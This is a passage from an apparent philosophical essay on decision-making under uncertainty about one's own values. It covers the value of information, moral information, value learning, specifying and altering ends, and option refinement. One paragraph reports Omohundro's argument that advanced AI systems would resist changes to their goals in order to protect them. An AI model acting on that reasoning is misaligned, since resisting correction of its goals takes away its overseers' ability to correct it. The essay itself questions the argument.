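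They also held that the prospect of learning should change an agent's first choice even when that choice has no influence on what it will learn. Houlding thinks this is a mistake, because news that will come anyway is no reason to prefer one first act to another. This is correct for the fruit, where today's lunch doesn't change tomorrow's options, but not in general. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 in the weight 0.7, so that Tell is worth 5.24 and Silent 4.84, and that waiting a day lowers the value by 0.2. If no news is coming, the agent should tell its friend today. If it will learn the right weight overnight whatever it does, it should wait, because deciding tomorrow is worth 6.04 − 0.2 = 5.84. If it tells its friend today, it cannot take back the truth, so it cannot act on what it learns overnight.

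### Keeping options open

The economist David Kreps built a theory around this reason for waiting in 1979. He considered how an agent ranks *menus*, which are sets of options from which it will choose later. In his model the worth of a menu M is

V(M) = Σ_θ P(θ) · max_{A in M} u(A, θ).

The agent will know its tastes by the time it chooses, so it values a menu by taking the value of the best option under each taste it might turn out to have and averaging these by its credences. With equal credence in the two weights, a menu of only Tell or only Silent is worth 5, but a menu with both is worth 6. Kreps called valuing a menu above its best single item a *preference for flexibility*. An agent that was sure of its tastes would never have this preference, so if someone gives something up to keep both options open, that is evidence that she is unsure what she will want.

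He proved that an agent's complete and consistent ranking of menus fits a model of this form if it meets two further conditions. First, adding options never makes a menu worse. Second, if adding certain options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it doesn't help either. The ranking does not determine the agent's credences, though, because doubling P(θ) and halving the utilities under θ leaves every menu's worth unchanged.

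### Paying to find out what one wants

Kreps's agent learns its tastes for free. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, study an agent that has to work for the knowledge, by thinking at some cost before it picks from the menu. They describe each way of thinking by the utility functions it might leave the agent with and how likely each is. If μ is such a way of thinking and c(μ) its cost, a menu is worth

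V(M) = max_μ [ Σ_u μ(u) · max_{A in M} u(A) − c(μ) ].

The agent chooses how hard to think, and its choice depends on which options it has. Suppose the effort of finding the right weight for honesty lowers its utility by 0.6, and its only other option is not to think at all.

| Menu | Worth without thinking | Worth after paying to learn w |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tell, Silent | 5 | 5.4 |
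| Tell, Silent, Hint | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The agent should think when its options are Tell and Silent. It should not think when it has only one option, or when it can give a Hint, because a Hint is a good enough compromise that the answer would be worth less than the effort of finding it.

Ergin and Sarver's central condition is *aversion to contingent planning*, a preference for learning which menu one faces before thinking about it. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent can choose between Tell and Silent or has to stay silent. If it sees the coin first, it can think only when thinking is useful, and expects 5.2. If it has to plan before the toss, it expects 4.9 if it thinks and 5 if it doesn't. An agent that lost nothing by thinking would be indifferent between the two arrangements.

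Such a model can be tested even though an agent's tastes and thoughts are private. Ergin and Sarver prove that choices among menus are enough to identify the possible ways of thinking, in this reduced form, and their costs. The model is less helpful as advice. To decide whether to spend 0.6 on thinking, the agent must already know what answers the thinking might produce and how likely each one is. Working that out also takes thinking, and the model does not include the cost of it.

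### What moral information is worth

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply the same kind of calculation to ethics. They use *moral information* to mean anything that should change one's credence in a fundamental moral claim, including arguments, intuitions and experiences. Its worth is the expected value of the best decision with the information, minus that of the best decision without it.

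Their main example is a foundation with $10 million to give away. Every $100 can either buy malaria nets that provide one year of healthy human life or fund a campaign that moves 3,800 hens out of cages for a year. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that better conditions for hens have no moral value. She has a 1% credence that improving a hen's year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. Spending the full $10 million on nets is then worth 100,000 healthy human years, and spending it on the hen campaign is worth an expected 38,000, so she should fund the nets.

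If she could find out for certain whether the hens matter, there would be a 1% chance that she would switch, and switching would gain 3.7 million years. The information is worth 1% of that gain, or 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through nets. If she had to pay for the inquiry out of the $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it.

Reading moral philosophy would never make her certain, so MacAskill and colleagues repeat the calculation for an inquiry that only sometimes gives the right answer.

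| Reliability of the inquiry | Chance that it favours the hens | Her credence that hens matter if it does | Worth of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | about $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | about $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | nothing |

The inquiry is worth nothing once its reliability falls to about 73%, because below that she would fund the nets whatever it found. So the case for moral research depends heavily on how reliable it is, which is hard to judge. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study has changed one's mind, and how much difference the changes made. They accept that people who change their minds after reading philosophy are probably often just overreacting to the latest argument, but point out that self-interest, conformity and status quo bias also make people more reluctant to change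 their moral views than they ought to be.

The second example is Sophie, who has to choose between two forty-year careers. As a lawyer she could improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each, and as an aid worker she could save a hundred strangers. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times more than benefits to strangers, and has a 5% credence that the two matter equally. Law therefore has the higher expected value, at 660 units to 595. Knowing the truth would be worth 467 units, and if she had only those forty years, she should give up at most a little over sixteen of them to learn it. If a couple of years of study would teach her most of what she needs, she should stop there.

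### Putting rival utilities on one scale

The figure of sixteen years for Sophie depends on an assumption about how values compare across the two views. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that helping her family has the same value on both, so if she should be impartial, strangers matter a hundred times more than she thought. If she instead holds the value of helping strangers fixed, impartiality means her family matters a hundred times less. Her credences are the same, but the value of knowing the truth falls from 467 units to 4.67, and the sixteen years fall to under four months.

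Elsewhere in the book, MacAskill and colleagues discuss this kind of choice for animals. Someone who comes to think that animals and humans matter equally may be raising the value of animal welfare or lowering the value of human welfare. MacAskill and colleagues treat these as two different moral theories and allow an agent to have some credence in each. This description seems sensible, but it gives the agent one more thing to be unsure about.

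The same problem affects the agent with the hard truth. Honesty and kindness matter in the ratio 3 to 7 on one of its candidates and 7 to 3 on the other. Making the weights add up to 1 fixes the scale, though it may look like harmless bookkeeping. The table gives the expected worth of each act, with equal credence in the two ratios throughout.

| What stays the same on both candidates | Tell | Silent |
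|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two weights, at 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The weight of kindness, at 1 | 13.05 | 11.14 |
| The weight of honesty, at 1 | 10.76 | 12.67 |

The agent is indifferent in the first row, should tell in the second and should stay silent in the third. Good's theorem holds in every row, so it does not help the agent pick one.

Houlding discusses two remedies. The first, from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, assumes that every candidate utility function has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, which gives two fixed points for the scale. This assumption fails here because Tell is the better act on one candidate and Silent on the other. In the second, Houlding has the agent rank gambles over outcomes paired with tastes, such as telling the truth when honesty really has the higher weight. Nobody could play these gambles, since an agent can't choose its true tastes.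 Houlding accepts this and points out that ordinary utility theory also relies on hypothetical choices. But an agent that could confidently make all these comparisons would already know a great deal about its values.

### Inferring values from behaviour

In computer science, the learner is usually an outside observer, such as a machine that has to work out what a person wants. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, where a reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with someone's behaviour, assumes it is at least roughly optimal, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

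Many reward functions would usually explain the same choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple case of someone who always picks *a* when *b* and *c* are also available. Her choices show that she likes *a* best, but not how she ranks *b* and *c*. One response, called *preference-based* reinforcement learning, is to collect pairwise comparisons, including comparisons between options she would never choose, and fit a reward function to those.

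Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that in a simple setting a person's values are easier to infer when the person is uncertain about the facts. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If a doctor treats at 25% and not at 15%, her c lies between the two. If the tests were always conclusive, every doctor would treat exactly the patients who were having heart attacks, and an observer would learn nothing about c. The number of decisions the observer needs is roughly proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the error the observer will tolerate and p measures how many cases fall close to the doctor's threshold.

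An agent could use this method on its own past. If it has told the truth in cases like the original one, where the break-even weight is 0.5, and kept quiet in cases where silence was kinder and the break-even weight was 0.58, its weight for honesty apparently lies between the two. However, this assumes that it acted on its values. If it kept quiet because it dreaded the conversation, an observer who assumed the silence reflected its values would underestimate how much it cares about honesty. Laidlaw and Russell relax the assumption of perfect choice, showing that an observer can still recover c if the doctor uses the best rule from some limited set, for example because she ignores part of the patient's record. If the observer does not know which set she uses, it needs further assumptions. These results do not obviously cover a person who knows what would be best and does something else.

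*Assistance games* make the learning cooperative. In the version Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot work toward the same reward, which only the person knows. The robot therefore has a reason to watch her and defer to what it learns, and she has a reason to act in ways that teach it. The standard game doesn't fit an agent with unsettled values, because it assumes the person already knows her reward function.

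A system can also ask questions. Houlding describes work by Urszula Chajewska and colleagues in which a program questions a person about their preferences one step at a time and stops as soon as one decision is clearly best. In the hard truth example, it would be enough to ask whether honesty matters more than kindness. Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may find such comparisons hard to judge in the abstract, and may answer differently from how they would choose in real life. Observing people's actual choices avoids that problem, but the system can't control which choices come up.

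As of 2026, these lines of work have been only partly combined. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values, and that agents in assistance games learn to act as people want without representing what any value means. Their own method learns from fixed datasets, and they leave active questioning for future work.

### Learning the features as well as the weights

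Most of these systems describe options by a list of features and learn how much each feature counts. Like reweighting, this leaves the value dimensions as they were. Others learn the features too.

Boutilier and colleagues developed *feature elicitation* around 2010 for cases where a person cares about something the system has no definition of. Someone buying a car may want a safe one, and her own idea of safety may combine several features listed in the catalogue. The system asks her whether particular cars count as safe, and combines her answers with what it has learned about her other preferences. It can stop once it has enough information to recommend a good car, even if it hasn't determined exactly what she means by "safe".

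In 2021, Andreea Bobu and colleagues addressed a similar problem in robots with a method called *feature expansive reward learning*. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and a person pushes the arm away from a laptop. If none of the robot's features can explain the push, reweighting them would teach it the wrong lesson. The robot instead asks the person to guide the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. It learns the new feature from several such movements, adds it to its existing features, and only then relearns the weights.

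This goes beyond finding w, since the learner gains a value dimension it lacked at the start. But the person already had that dimension, and could recognise a safe car or a badly placed cup when she saw one. It is a further question whether an agent that refines its own values is doing the same thing.

### Learning what values mean and how an agent ranks them

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) separate the two tasks explicitly, starting from a list of named values. A *grounding function* scores how far each option promotes each value, as the honesty and kindness scores do in the case of the friend. A *value system* then combines these scores using the agent's own weights. In their example, a short route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates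 the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though efficiency matters more to her and the city route is more efficient.

The first stage learns the scores from comparisons. For each value separately, experts compare two courses of action and state how much more one promotes that value than the other. If the scores are a and b, the stated degree is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), which is 0.5 when they are equal and about 0.73 when the first is one point higher. A neural network then adjusts its scores until they reproduce these degrees. The second stage adds the scores together, so a ranking without degrees would not be enough, for the same reason that a ranking could not separate a good compromise from a clumsy one in Levi's theory. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the learned scores for the compared courses of action differ from the true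 ones only by a constant, which does not affect any weighted choice between them.

The second stage watches an agent act and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that would explain its behaviour.

The researchers tested both stages in two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (good and safe practice) against proximity (saving people at all costs). In the other, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai. The first stage used 10,000 comparisons for each value in the firefighter simulation and 7,000 for each in the driving simulation. With the learned scores and the true weights, the system correctly ranked random pairs of courses of action more than 98% of the time for the firefighter and every time for the drivers.

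The second stage recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002 but was less accurate for the drivers. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, and the system inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. It still reproduced the driver's routes and correctly predicted 95% of preferences between random pairs of routes. It misjudged the weights because fast roads also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time behaves much like one who also cares about the environment. The error is harmless as long as the roads stay the same. If a new road were fast but wasted fuel, the system could easily choose the wrong route for this driver.

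These results probably overstate how well the method works. The comparisons came from the simulations' own reward functions, so they contained no human error, and the second stage had access to each agent's full decision rule instead of a limited sample of its behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results would carry over to real data. In 2025, they and a colleague tested a related method on a real dataset, using preferences without degrees, but only for single choices, not sequences of actions.

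The method also assumes that everyone in a society understands each value in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that this can fail for fairness, which may mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the work. Someone who had not yet decided between those meanings could not give consistent comparisons, so the first stage would have no settled meaning to learn.

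## Specifying a value and altering it

Someone who has not decided between two meanings of fairness has to make the value more specific herself. Philosophers have mostly discussed this as reasoning about *ends*, the things an agent pursues for their own sake, and many have doubted that such reasoning is possible.

### Reasoning about ends

The doubt goes back to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. He said that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai took the opposite side in a 1962 paper called "Deliberation Is of Ends", and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* credits him with the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. This view has some merit. Once an agent has fixed its goal, an expert can often find the best route to it, but the expert can't tell the agent whether the goal is worth the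 setbacks to its other goals.

In the 1970s, David Wiggins read Aristotle more generously, taking his phrase for "means" to cover anything that contributes to an end, including the things the end would consist in. Someone who wants an enjoyable evening usually has trouble working out what would count as one, not finding a technique for producing it. She can't look for the means until she has worked that out.

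The philosopher Henry Richardson developed this idea into a full theory in his 1994 book *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*. Garver's review, which has the same title, gives two examples of how deliberation can change an end. In the first, a person specifies her end. She wants her country to be secure and comes to want to act courageously for its own sake, which turns a distant goal into something she can do herself. In the second, a person replaces his end. He wants to be a doctor, but law school appeals to him more as he sees more of medicine.

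### What counts as specifying a norm

Richardson's account applies to ends and to norms, such as "be honest". Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, points out that the norms people start from need not be absolute, meaning that they need not hold for every possible act. This leaves an agent room to say more exactly what a norm requires. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out Richardson's three conditions for a new norm to specify an old one:

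1. If one reads both norms as having no exceptions, everything that satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one.
2. The new norm adds substantive clauses, which say for example what to do, when, how, by what means or to whom. Rearranging the old norm's logical form or just creating an exception is not enough.
3. The added clauses are relevant to the old norm.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. DeMarco and Ford (2006), in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, illustrate this with a rule that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote the most influential textbook in medical ethics, offered as a specification of respect for autonomy: "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant." An advance directive tells doctors how to treat a patient who can no longer decide. But a patient may change her mind without updating it. A doctor who then follows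 the directive satisfies the rule without respecting her autonomy, so the rule probably isn't a specification in Richardson's sense.

The method is meant to reduce the need for weighing. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would help him, so that respect for autonomy conflicts with the duty to do good. One can add clauses to both norms about whether the patient is competent and how large and certain the benefit is. The norms may then be compatible, in which case nobody has to decide which matters more. Richardson claims this works often, though not always.

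### Is a specification arbitrary?

An agent can specify almost any value in several ways, and it may favor some of them for bad reasons. Someone who dreads telling her friend the truth will be drawn to the idea that honesty only forbids false statements. DeMarco and Ford note that Beauchamp and Childress, who adopted Richardson's method, warned that a specification may be arbitrary or lack impartiality. This is awkward for Richardson, because he himself criticized weighing principles by intuition for its "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" (quoted in Furlan).

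Richardson had raised the problem himself in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986). Drawing on Aristotle, he answered that an agent should choose the specification that fits best with all its other ends. Trained perception helps the agent notice which of those ends are at stake in a situation. His later chapter *Practical coherence* (1994) adds that a step from a norm to a conclusion can be reasonable without being a deduction, because the agent's other norms can support it, and none of these norms has to rank above all the others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Richardson follows John Rawls in holding that an agent can revise particular judgments in light of principles, and vice versa.

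Suppose the agent who dreads the conversation was once angry with her sister for keeping bad news from her, although the sister said nothing false. If honesty only forbids false statements, the sister was not dishonest, and the agent has to withdraw that complaint. If she can't, the convenient reading fits badly with her other views. So the requirement of fit does put some pressure on her.

That pressure may not be enough, though, because she could withdraw the complaint. Richardson (1994), in *Reflective sovereignty*, leaves every commitment open to revision, so a person could revise whatever is inconvenient and end up with values that fit together very well. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), another dissertation, adds that even a minor change in circumstances can radically change which set of goals is most coherent. An agent that follows coherence alone may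 therefore never settle on one. I think Richardson's reply shows that specification *need not* be arbitrary, but it doesn't guarantee that any given specification isn't.

DeMarco and Ford object instead that specification hides the weighing it was supposed to replace. They discuss Richardson's case of a severely malformed newborn whose parents want doctors to withhold food and fluids. The relevant norms are to avoid killing, to respect parents' reasonable choices and to help patients. Richardson specifies the norm against killing so that it no longer generally covers a human being who has never been self-conscious and who either could not become so or would be better off dead. But deciding whether someone would be better off dead requires weighing, and anyone who later reads the finished norm will not see what was weighed. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) makes the related point that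 specifying and weighing both depend on a view of what is good and bad for people.

### What specifying honesty is worth

The hard-truth example shows when specifying a value removes the need for weighing and when it doesn't. Suppose the honesty score of 3 that Silent has had until now is an average over two accounts of what the agent's value of honesty requires. The agent gives the two accounts equal credence, and Silent scores 8 on one and −2 on the other. Tell scores 8 on both. Honesty and kindness each have a weight of 0.5.

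| What honesty requires | Honesty of Tell | Honesty of Silent | Overall worth of Tell | Overall worth of Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert nothing false | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Volunteer the truth | 8 | −2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Not yet settled | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If the agent chooses now, it expects 5 points from either act. If it first learns what honesty requires, it will either stay silent and get 7.5 or tell and get 5, depending on what it learns. The average is 6.25, so the inquiry is worth 1.25 points, even though it changes neither the acts nor the weights.

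The gain from settling the question depends on how much weight the agent gives honesty. Below a weight of one third, the agent should stay silent under either meaning, so it gains nothing. The gain is largest at a weight of 0.5 and falls to 0.75 at a weight of 0.7.

Specifying a value can also make learning its weight less valuable. Suppose the agent is unsure about the meaning of honesty and, independently, about whether its weight is 0.3 or 0.7. Learning only the weight is worth 1 point, as before, learning only the meaning is worth 1.25, and learning both is worth 1.375. Once the agent knows the meaning, learning the weight adds only 0.125 points.

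This is because one of the two meanings makes the conflict disappear. If honesty only forbids false statements, Silent is as honest as Tell and much kinder, so there is nothing left to weigh. If honesty requires volunteering the truth, the conflict is sharper, and the agent still needs a weight. *Brevi riflessioni sullo specificazionismo morale, e i suoi limiti* (2025), an Italian paper on the limits of Richardson's model, similarly finds specification useful for clearing up apparent tensions but less effective in hard conflicts.

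All these figures are based on the assumption that the agent finds out what honesty means. An agent that picked a meaning instead could pick "assert nothing false" every time, and its best act would then be worth 7.5 instead of 5. That would be a bit like a student raising her grade by choosing an easier exam. Specifying brings a real gain only if the agent settles on a meaning for some reason other than the score it produces, and for Richardson that reason is fit.

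### Refinement, development and replacement

Nora Ammann, who argues that human values are malleable, divides value change into three kinds. In *refinement*, a person adopts a more nuanced, elaborate or context-sensitive version of a value. Her example is Clara, who used to think honesty meant not saying things she knew were false and now thinks it also rules out other ways of deceiving people. In *development*, a person adds a value without giving one up, as when Bob, who already values courage, comes to value compassion too. In *replacement*, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when Anna becomes a vegetarian after changing her view of the moral status of animals.

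Clara has specified her value and Anna has altered hers. Bob's case is less obvious, since his old value is intact but his choices may still change. Suppose the agent deciding whether to tell a hard truth comes to value loyalty, gives it a weight of 0.2 and leaves 0.4 each for honesty and kindness. If Tell scores 8 for loyalty and Silent scores 3, Tell is now worth 5.6 and Silent 4.6. The new value has broken the tie, and choosing Tell is no worse by the old standard, on which both acts are worth 5. It could have been worse if the old standard had favoured Silent.

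Ammann also tests whether a value has really changed by asking whether it could have developed differently. Clara might instead have formed a view about white lies, or about how far she must go to avoid misleading people. If only one outcome had been possible, one could say she had held the later value all along without knowing it.

This test makes the 1.25 points harder to interpret. If the agent's honesty could develop in either direction, its credence of 0.5 is a forecast of what it will come to think, not an estimate of what it already means by honesty. The sum is still 6.25, but it is now the rating the agent expects to give its choice afterwards. I would still count this as a gain if the agent accepts in advance that either meaning would be a fair reading of what it cares about. Otherwise, the case is closer to alteration.

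Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change* that people's *fundamental* preferences, the ones on which their other preferences rest, sometimes change. Some people would deny this and say that every apparent change in values comes from a change in belief. For example, someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates may lose interest when she learns that it is empty, though her taste for chocolate is the same as before.

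Ammann answers the claim that values never change by arguing that one can always invent a deeper value that stayed the same. If Garry comes to love poetry, one can say that he only ever wanted pleasure, but this doesn't help predict whether he will come to like jazz. She also argues that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they had never thought of, so they can't have had a hidden attitude to each one. These are good arguments against the claim, but they don't show that Garry's values changed.

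### White lies

Suppose the agent used to think honesty forbids all deception, and now thinks it permits small lies that spare people pointless pain. By Ammann's definition this looks like refinement, because the new value is more nuanced and sensitive to context. Richardson's conditions seem to count against that, because someone who tells such a lie complies with the new norm but breaks the old one, and because the new norm looks like the old one with an exception.

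However, Richardson's own norm about killing has the same structure. If the old norm has no exceptions, doctors who end the life of a newborn not covered by the new norm comply with the new norm but break the old one. Richardson could reply that the new norm doesn't apply to such newborns, so nobody *satisfies* it by killing one. But one could say the same about white lies, and then the first condition would allow almost any loosening of a rule. The conditions work fairly well for changes that make a norm stricter, like Clara's, but much less well for changes that relax it.

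It seems better to ask what the agent was unsure about beforehand. If it had wondered whether honesty really forbids white lies, the permissive reading was already a candidate for what it valued, and the agent specifies its value by adopting that reading. If it had been certain that honesty forbids them and then gradually stopped minding, it has altered its value. A move between the same two norms can therefore be either a specification or an alteration. This test is weak because it relies on memory, and an agent that has relaxed its standards would probably like to remember that it always had doubts.

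### Dropping a value

The clearest alterations remove a value entirely. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights, as in the original example, and then stops caring about honesty, so that only kindness counts. Silent is now worth 7 and Tell 2. Silent is still worth 5 by the agent's old utilities.

The agent's score is now 2 points higher, but its friend is no better off, and neither is anything else the agent used to care about. If a higher score were enough, the agent should have dropped kindness instead, since Tell would then be worth 8. The two alterations lead to opposite acts, and each looks like an improvement if one considers only the new score.

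Part of the problem is that the old and new utilities have no common scale. Even with a common scale, one would still have to decide which function to use to judge the result. When the agent specified honesty, it could use a single standard throughout, its original value averaged over the two things that value might mean, but it has no such average when it alters a value.

### Judging by present values

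One answer is that the agent should judge any change by the values it has now. Suppose honesty has a settled weight of 0.7, so that Tell is worth 6.2 and Silent 4.2. If the agent stopped valuing honesty, it would choose Silent, which is worth 2 points less by its present values.

An agent that acts on its present values will choose an act at least as good, by those values, as any it would choose with different values. Unless the change itself brings some reward, the agent can't expect to gain by changing its values and may well lose, so it has a reason to protect its goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this argument to predict that advanced AI systems would resist changes to their goals. His example was a book-loving agent that would not want to be turned into one that enjoys burning books.

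People sometimes protect their ends in a similar way by refusing to reason about them. Garver suggests that some may think it safer to accept an end without reasons, because an end that rests on reasons is open to later revision.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the agent's present values are complete and that the agent doesn't doubt them. An agent that permits any honesty weight from 0.3 to 0.7 has no single present standard to protect, and one that suspects its values are mistaken may welcome a change that would correct them. People also make choices that they know may change what they care about, such as having children or moving to a very different culture. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these *transformative experiences* and argues that people can't fully anticipate how such experiences will change them. Most people don't go out of their way to avoid them, which suggests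 that they don't treat their present values as the only standard.

### Judging by later values, or by an average

The agent can't choose between dropping honesty and dropping kindness by using the values it will have afterwards, because an alteration tends to produce an agent that approves of the result. If it drops honesty, it will prefer Silent by 7 to 2, and if it drops kindness, it will prefer Tell by 8 to 3.

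An agent's future values have a better claim to count in her decision when a change is coming anyway. Strohmaier and Messerli ask how someone should choose a course of studies if her preferred career might change by the time she finishes. It would be odd for her to plan only for the career she wants at eighteen.

In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should give a weight to each of her past, present and future selves and choose the act with the highest weighted average of their utilities. For example, an agent's present self might give honesty a weight of 0.7, while its later self will care only about kindness.

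| Whose utilities | Tell | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Later self | 2 | 7 |
| Average, with equal weight for each self | 4.1 | 5.6 |

With equal weights the agent should stay silent. It should tell only if its present self gets more than about 71% of the weight.

Averaging supplies a common standard, but it needs a common unit for the two selves' utilities, much as weighting rival moral theories by credence does. If the later self's utilities were half as large, Tell would win once the present self had about 56% of the weight. It is also hard to see what could determine the weights, apart from the present self's opinion of the later one. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who means to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document now that will give the land away, and asks his wife not to let him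 revoke it. He would hardly agree to give his middle-aged self's values equal weight. Whether he would be right to refuse depends on whether he should regard the change he expects as a corruption of his values.

Averaging also helps less when the agent is choosing which later self to have. Unless the weights prevent it, the agent could raise the average by becoming someone who is very easy to please.

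### Aspiration

Agnes Callard's work on *aspiration* is about people who set out to acquire a value. Someone might want to appreciate haute cuisine, or to become courageous, before she can fully see what is good about it. Callard says that such a person acts on *proleptic* reasons, which rest on a value she grasps only in part. Her present values don't justify the effort, since for now she may find the food merely fussy. She can't consult her later values either, because she doesn't have them yet. She is trying to see the value more clearly, and she expects her later self to be a better judge of it.

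This gives Callard a way to tell alterations apart, which the appeal to later values does not. An agent that drops honesty because it is tired of awkward conversations isn't aspiring to anything, but one that spends time with an unusually loyal friend because it senses it has missed something in loyalty may well be. Other people can sharpen this sense. Ammann imagines that Garry has a friend, Harriet, who loves poetry. He will get a clearer sense of its value if she tells him what she finds marvellous in it than if she calls it an effective way to get pleasure.

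Callard's answer works best if there really is something to appreciate. A recruit to a cult may also feel that he half understands something important and will understand it fully later, and he could find it hard to tell the difference. An aspirant also can't easily calculate an expected gain, because she would have to put a number on a value she can't yet see clearly.

### Commitment

Ruth Chang thinks that agents can create some of their reasons. Her paper *Hard Choices*, which shares its title with Levi's book, distinguishes *given* reasons, which do not depend on the agent's will, from *will-based* reasons, which the agent creates by committing to something. Will-based reasons matter when the given reasons are on a par. In her account, two options are on a par if they differ in value but the difference favours neither.

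Chang's main example is a choice between a career in law, which offers financial security, and one in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement. Suppose the two are on a par. A person can put her will behind the financial security of a legal career. She then has a reason to become a lawyer that she didn't have before, and she may now have most reason to choose law.

The agent with the hard truth could do the same if Tell and Silent were on a par, a relation that exact scores like those in the table can't represent. It could commit itself to being honest with this friend, and might then have most reason to tell. No inquiry could have found this answer in advance, because the commitment makes it the answer. The agent's given reasons did not favour silence, so it loses nothing by their standard.

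Given reasons also limit what a commitment can do. Chang criticises Kantians who make the will the only source of reasons, because people could then will themselves reasons to maim and murder. On her view, an agent whose given reasons clearly favour telling can't make silence right by committing itself to kindness. It also can't get rid of its given reasons to be honest by deciding not to care about them. So Chang's account covers adding a commitment much better than dropping a value.

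Chang accepts that an agent is free to undo a commitment a moment after making it, so one may doubt that the commitment can carry much weight. She replies by appealing to freedom. If all our reasons came from outside us, she argues, being rational would only be a matter of discovering and obeying them.

Chang also accepts that nobody has to commit. A person can *drift* into law because it is the safest path or because it will please her parents, without putting herself behind any of this. Drifting is rational too, since it doesn't go against her given reasons. On Chang's account, someone who commits to law helps to determine who she is, though she has not chosen a better career than someone who drifts into it.

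## The theorem that refining before choosing pays

An agent that alters its values has to decide which values to judge the result by. Option refinement mostly avoids this problem, because the agent still values honesty and kindness, with the same weights, and only splits its acts into more detailed ones. London and Mohseni prove that, under a few conditions, an agent that refines its options before choosing can expect to do better than one that chooses straight away.

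### Acts as propositions

The theorem needs a framework in which an agent can describe the same act roughly or in detail. Savage's theory makes this hard, because his outcomes have to be so specific that each is equally good whatever the state of the world. The philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, shows how demanding this is with the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. She might describe the outcomes as amounts of income. But money may be worth more to her when she is ill, because she has to pay for help, or less, because she enjoys it less. Savage's theory would require her to describe the outcomes so fully that her health made no further difference to their value, which could mean specifying how much support to expect from her family, what services the state provides and how she will be feeling.

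London and Mohseni instead use a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. Its basic objects are *propositions*, which can be true or false. "It rains" and "I tell my friend" are both propositions, and the agent has a credence and a utility for each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, acts are propositions that are special only because the agent has the power to make them true.

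In this theory, the utility of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true. Let X₁, X₂, … be ways for X to be true, exactly one of which holds if X does. Then

U(X) = Σᵢ P(Xᵢ | X) · U(Xᵢ).

Suppose the agent thinks that if it tells its friend the truth, it is equally likely to do so kindly, which is worth 8, or harshly, which is worth 2. Telling the truth is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The value of telling it kindly is itself an average over the ways of telling it kindly, and so on. The agent can stop at any level of detail and still apply the formula.

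Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, some set of credences and utilities represents them in this way. The most distinctive condition is *Averaging*, which implies that a proposition is never better than all the ways it could be true, or worse than all of them. The result is weaker than Savage's because the same preferences can fit two sets of credences that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely, and they may not fix the utility scale either. Further conditions, for example on the agent's judgments of what is more likely than what, can remove this ambiguity. London and Mohseni treat the utility scale as fixed except for its zero point and unit, as does the hard-truth example.

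*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework for other reasons. Savage's agents have to rank every function from states to outcomes, including acts they know to be impossible. Jeffrey's agents rank only what they think could happen, and they can also have beliefs about their own acts. But the framework doesn't specify a rule for choosing, and several rules are compatible with it. London and Mohseni use the simplest, which is to choose the act with the highest utility.

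### Coarse and fine descriptions

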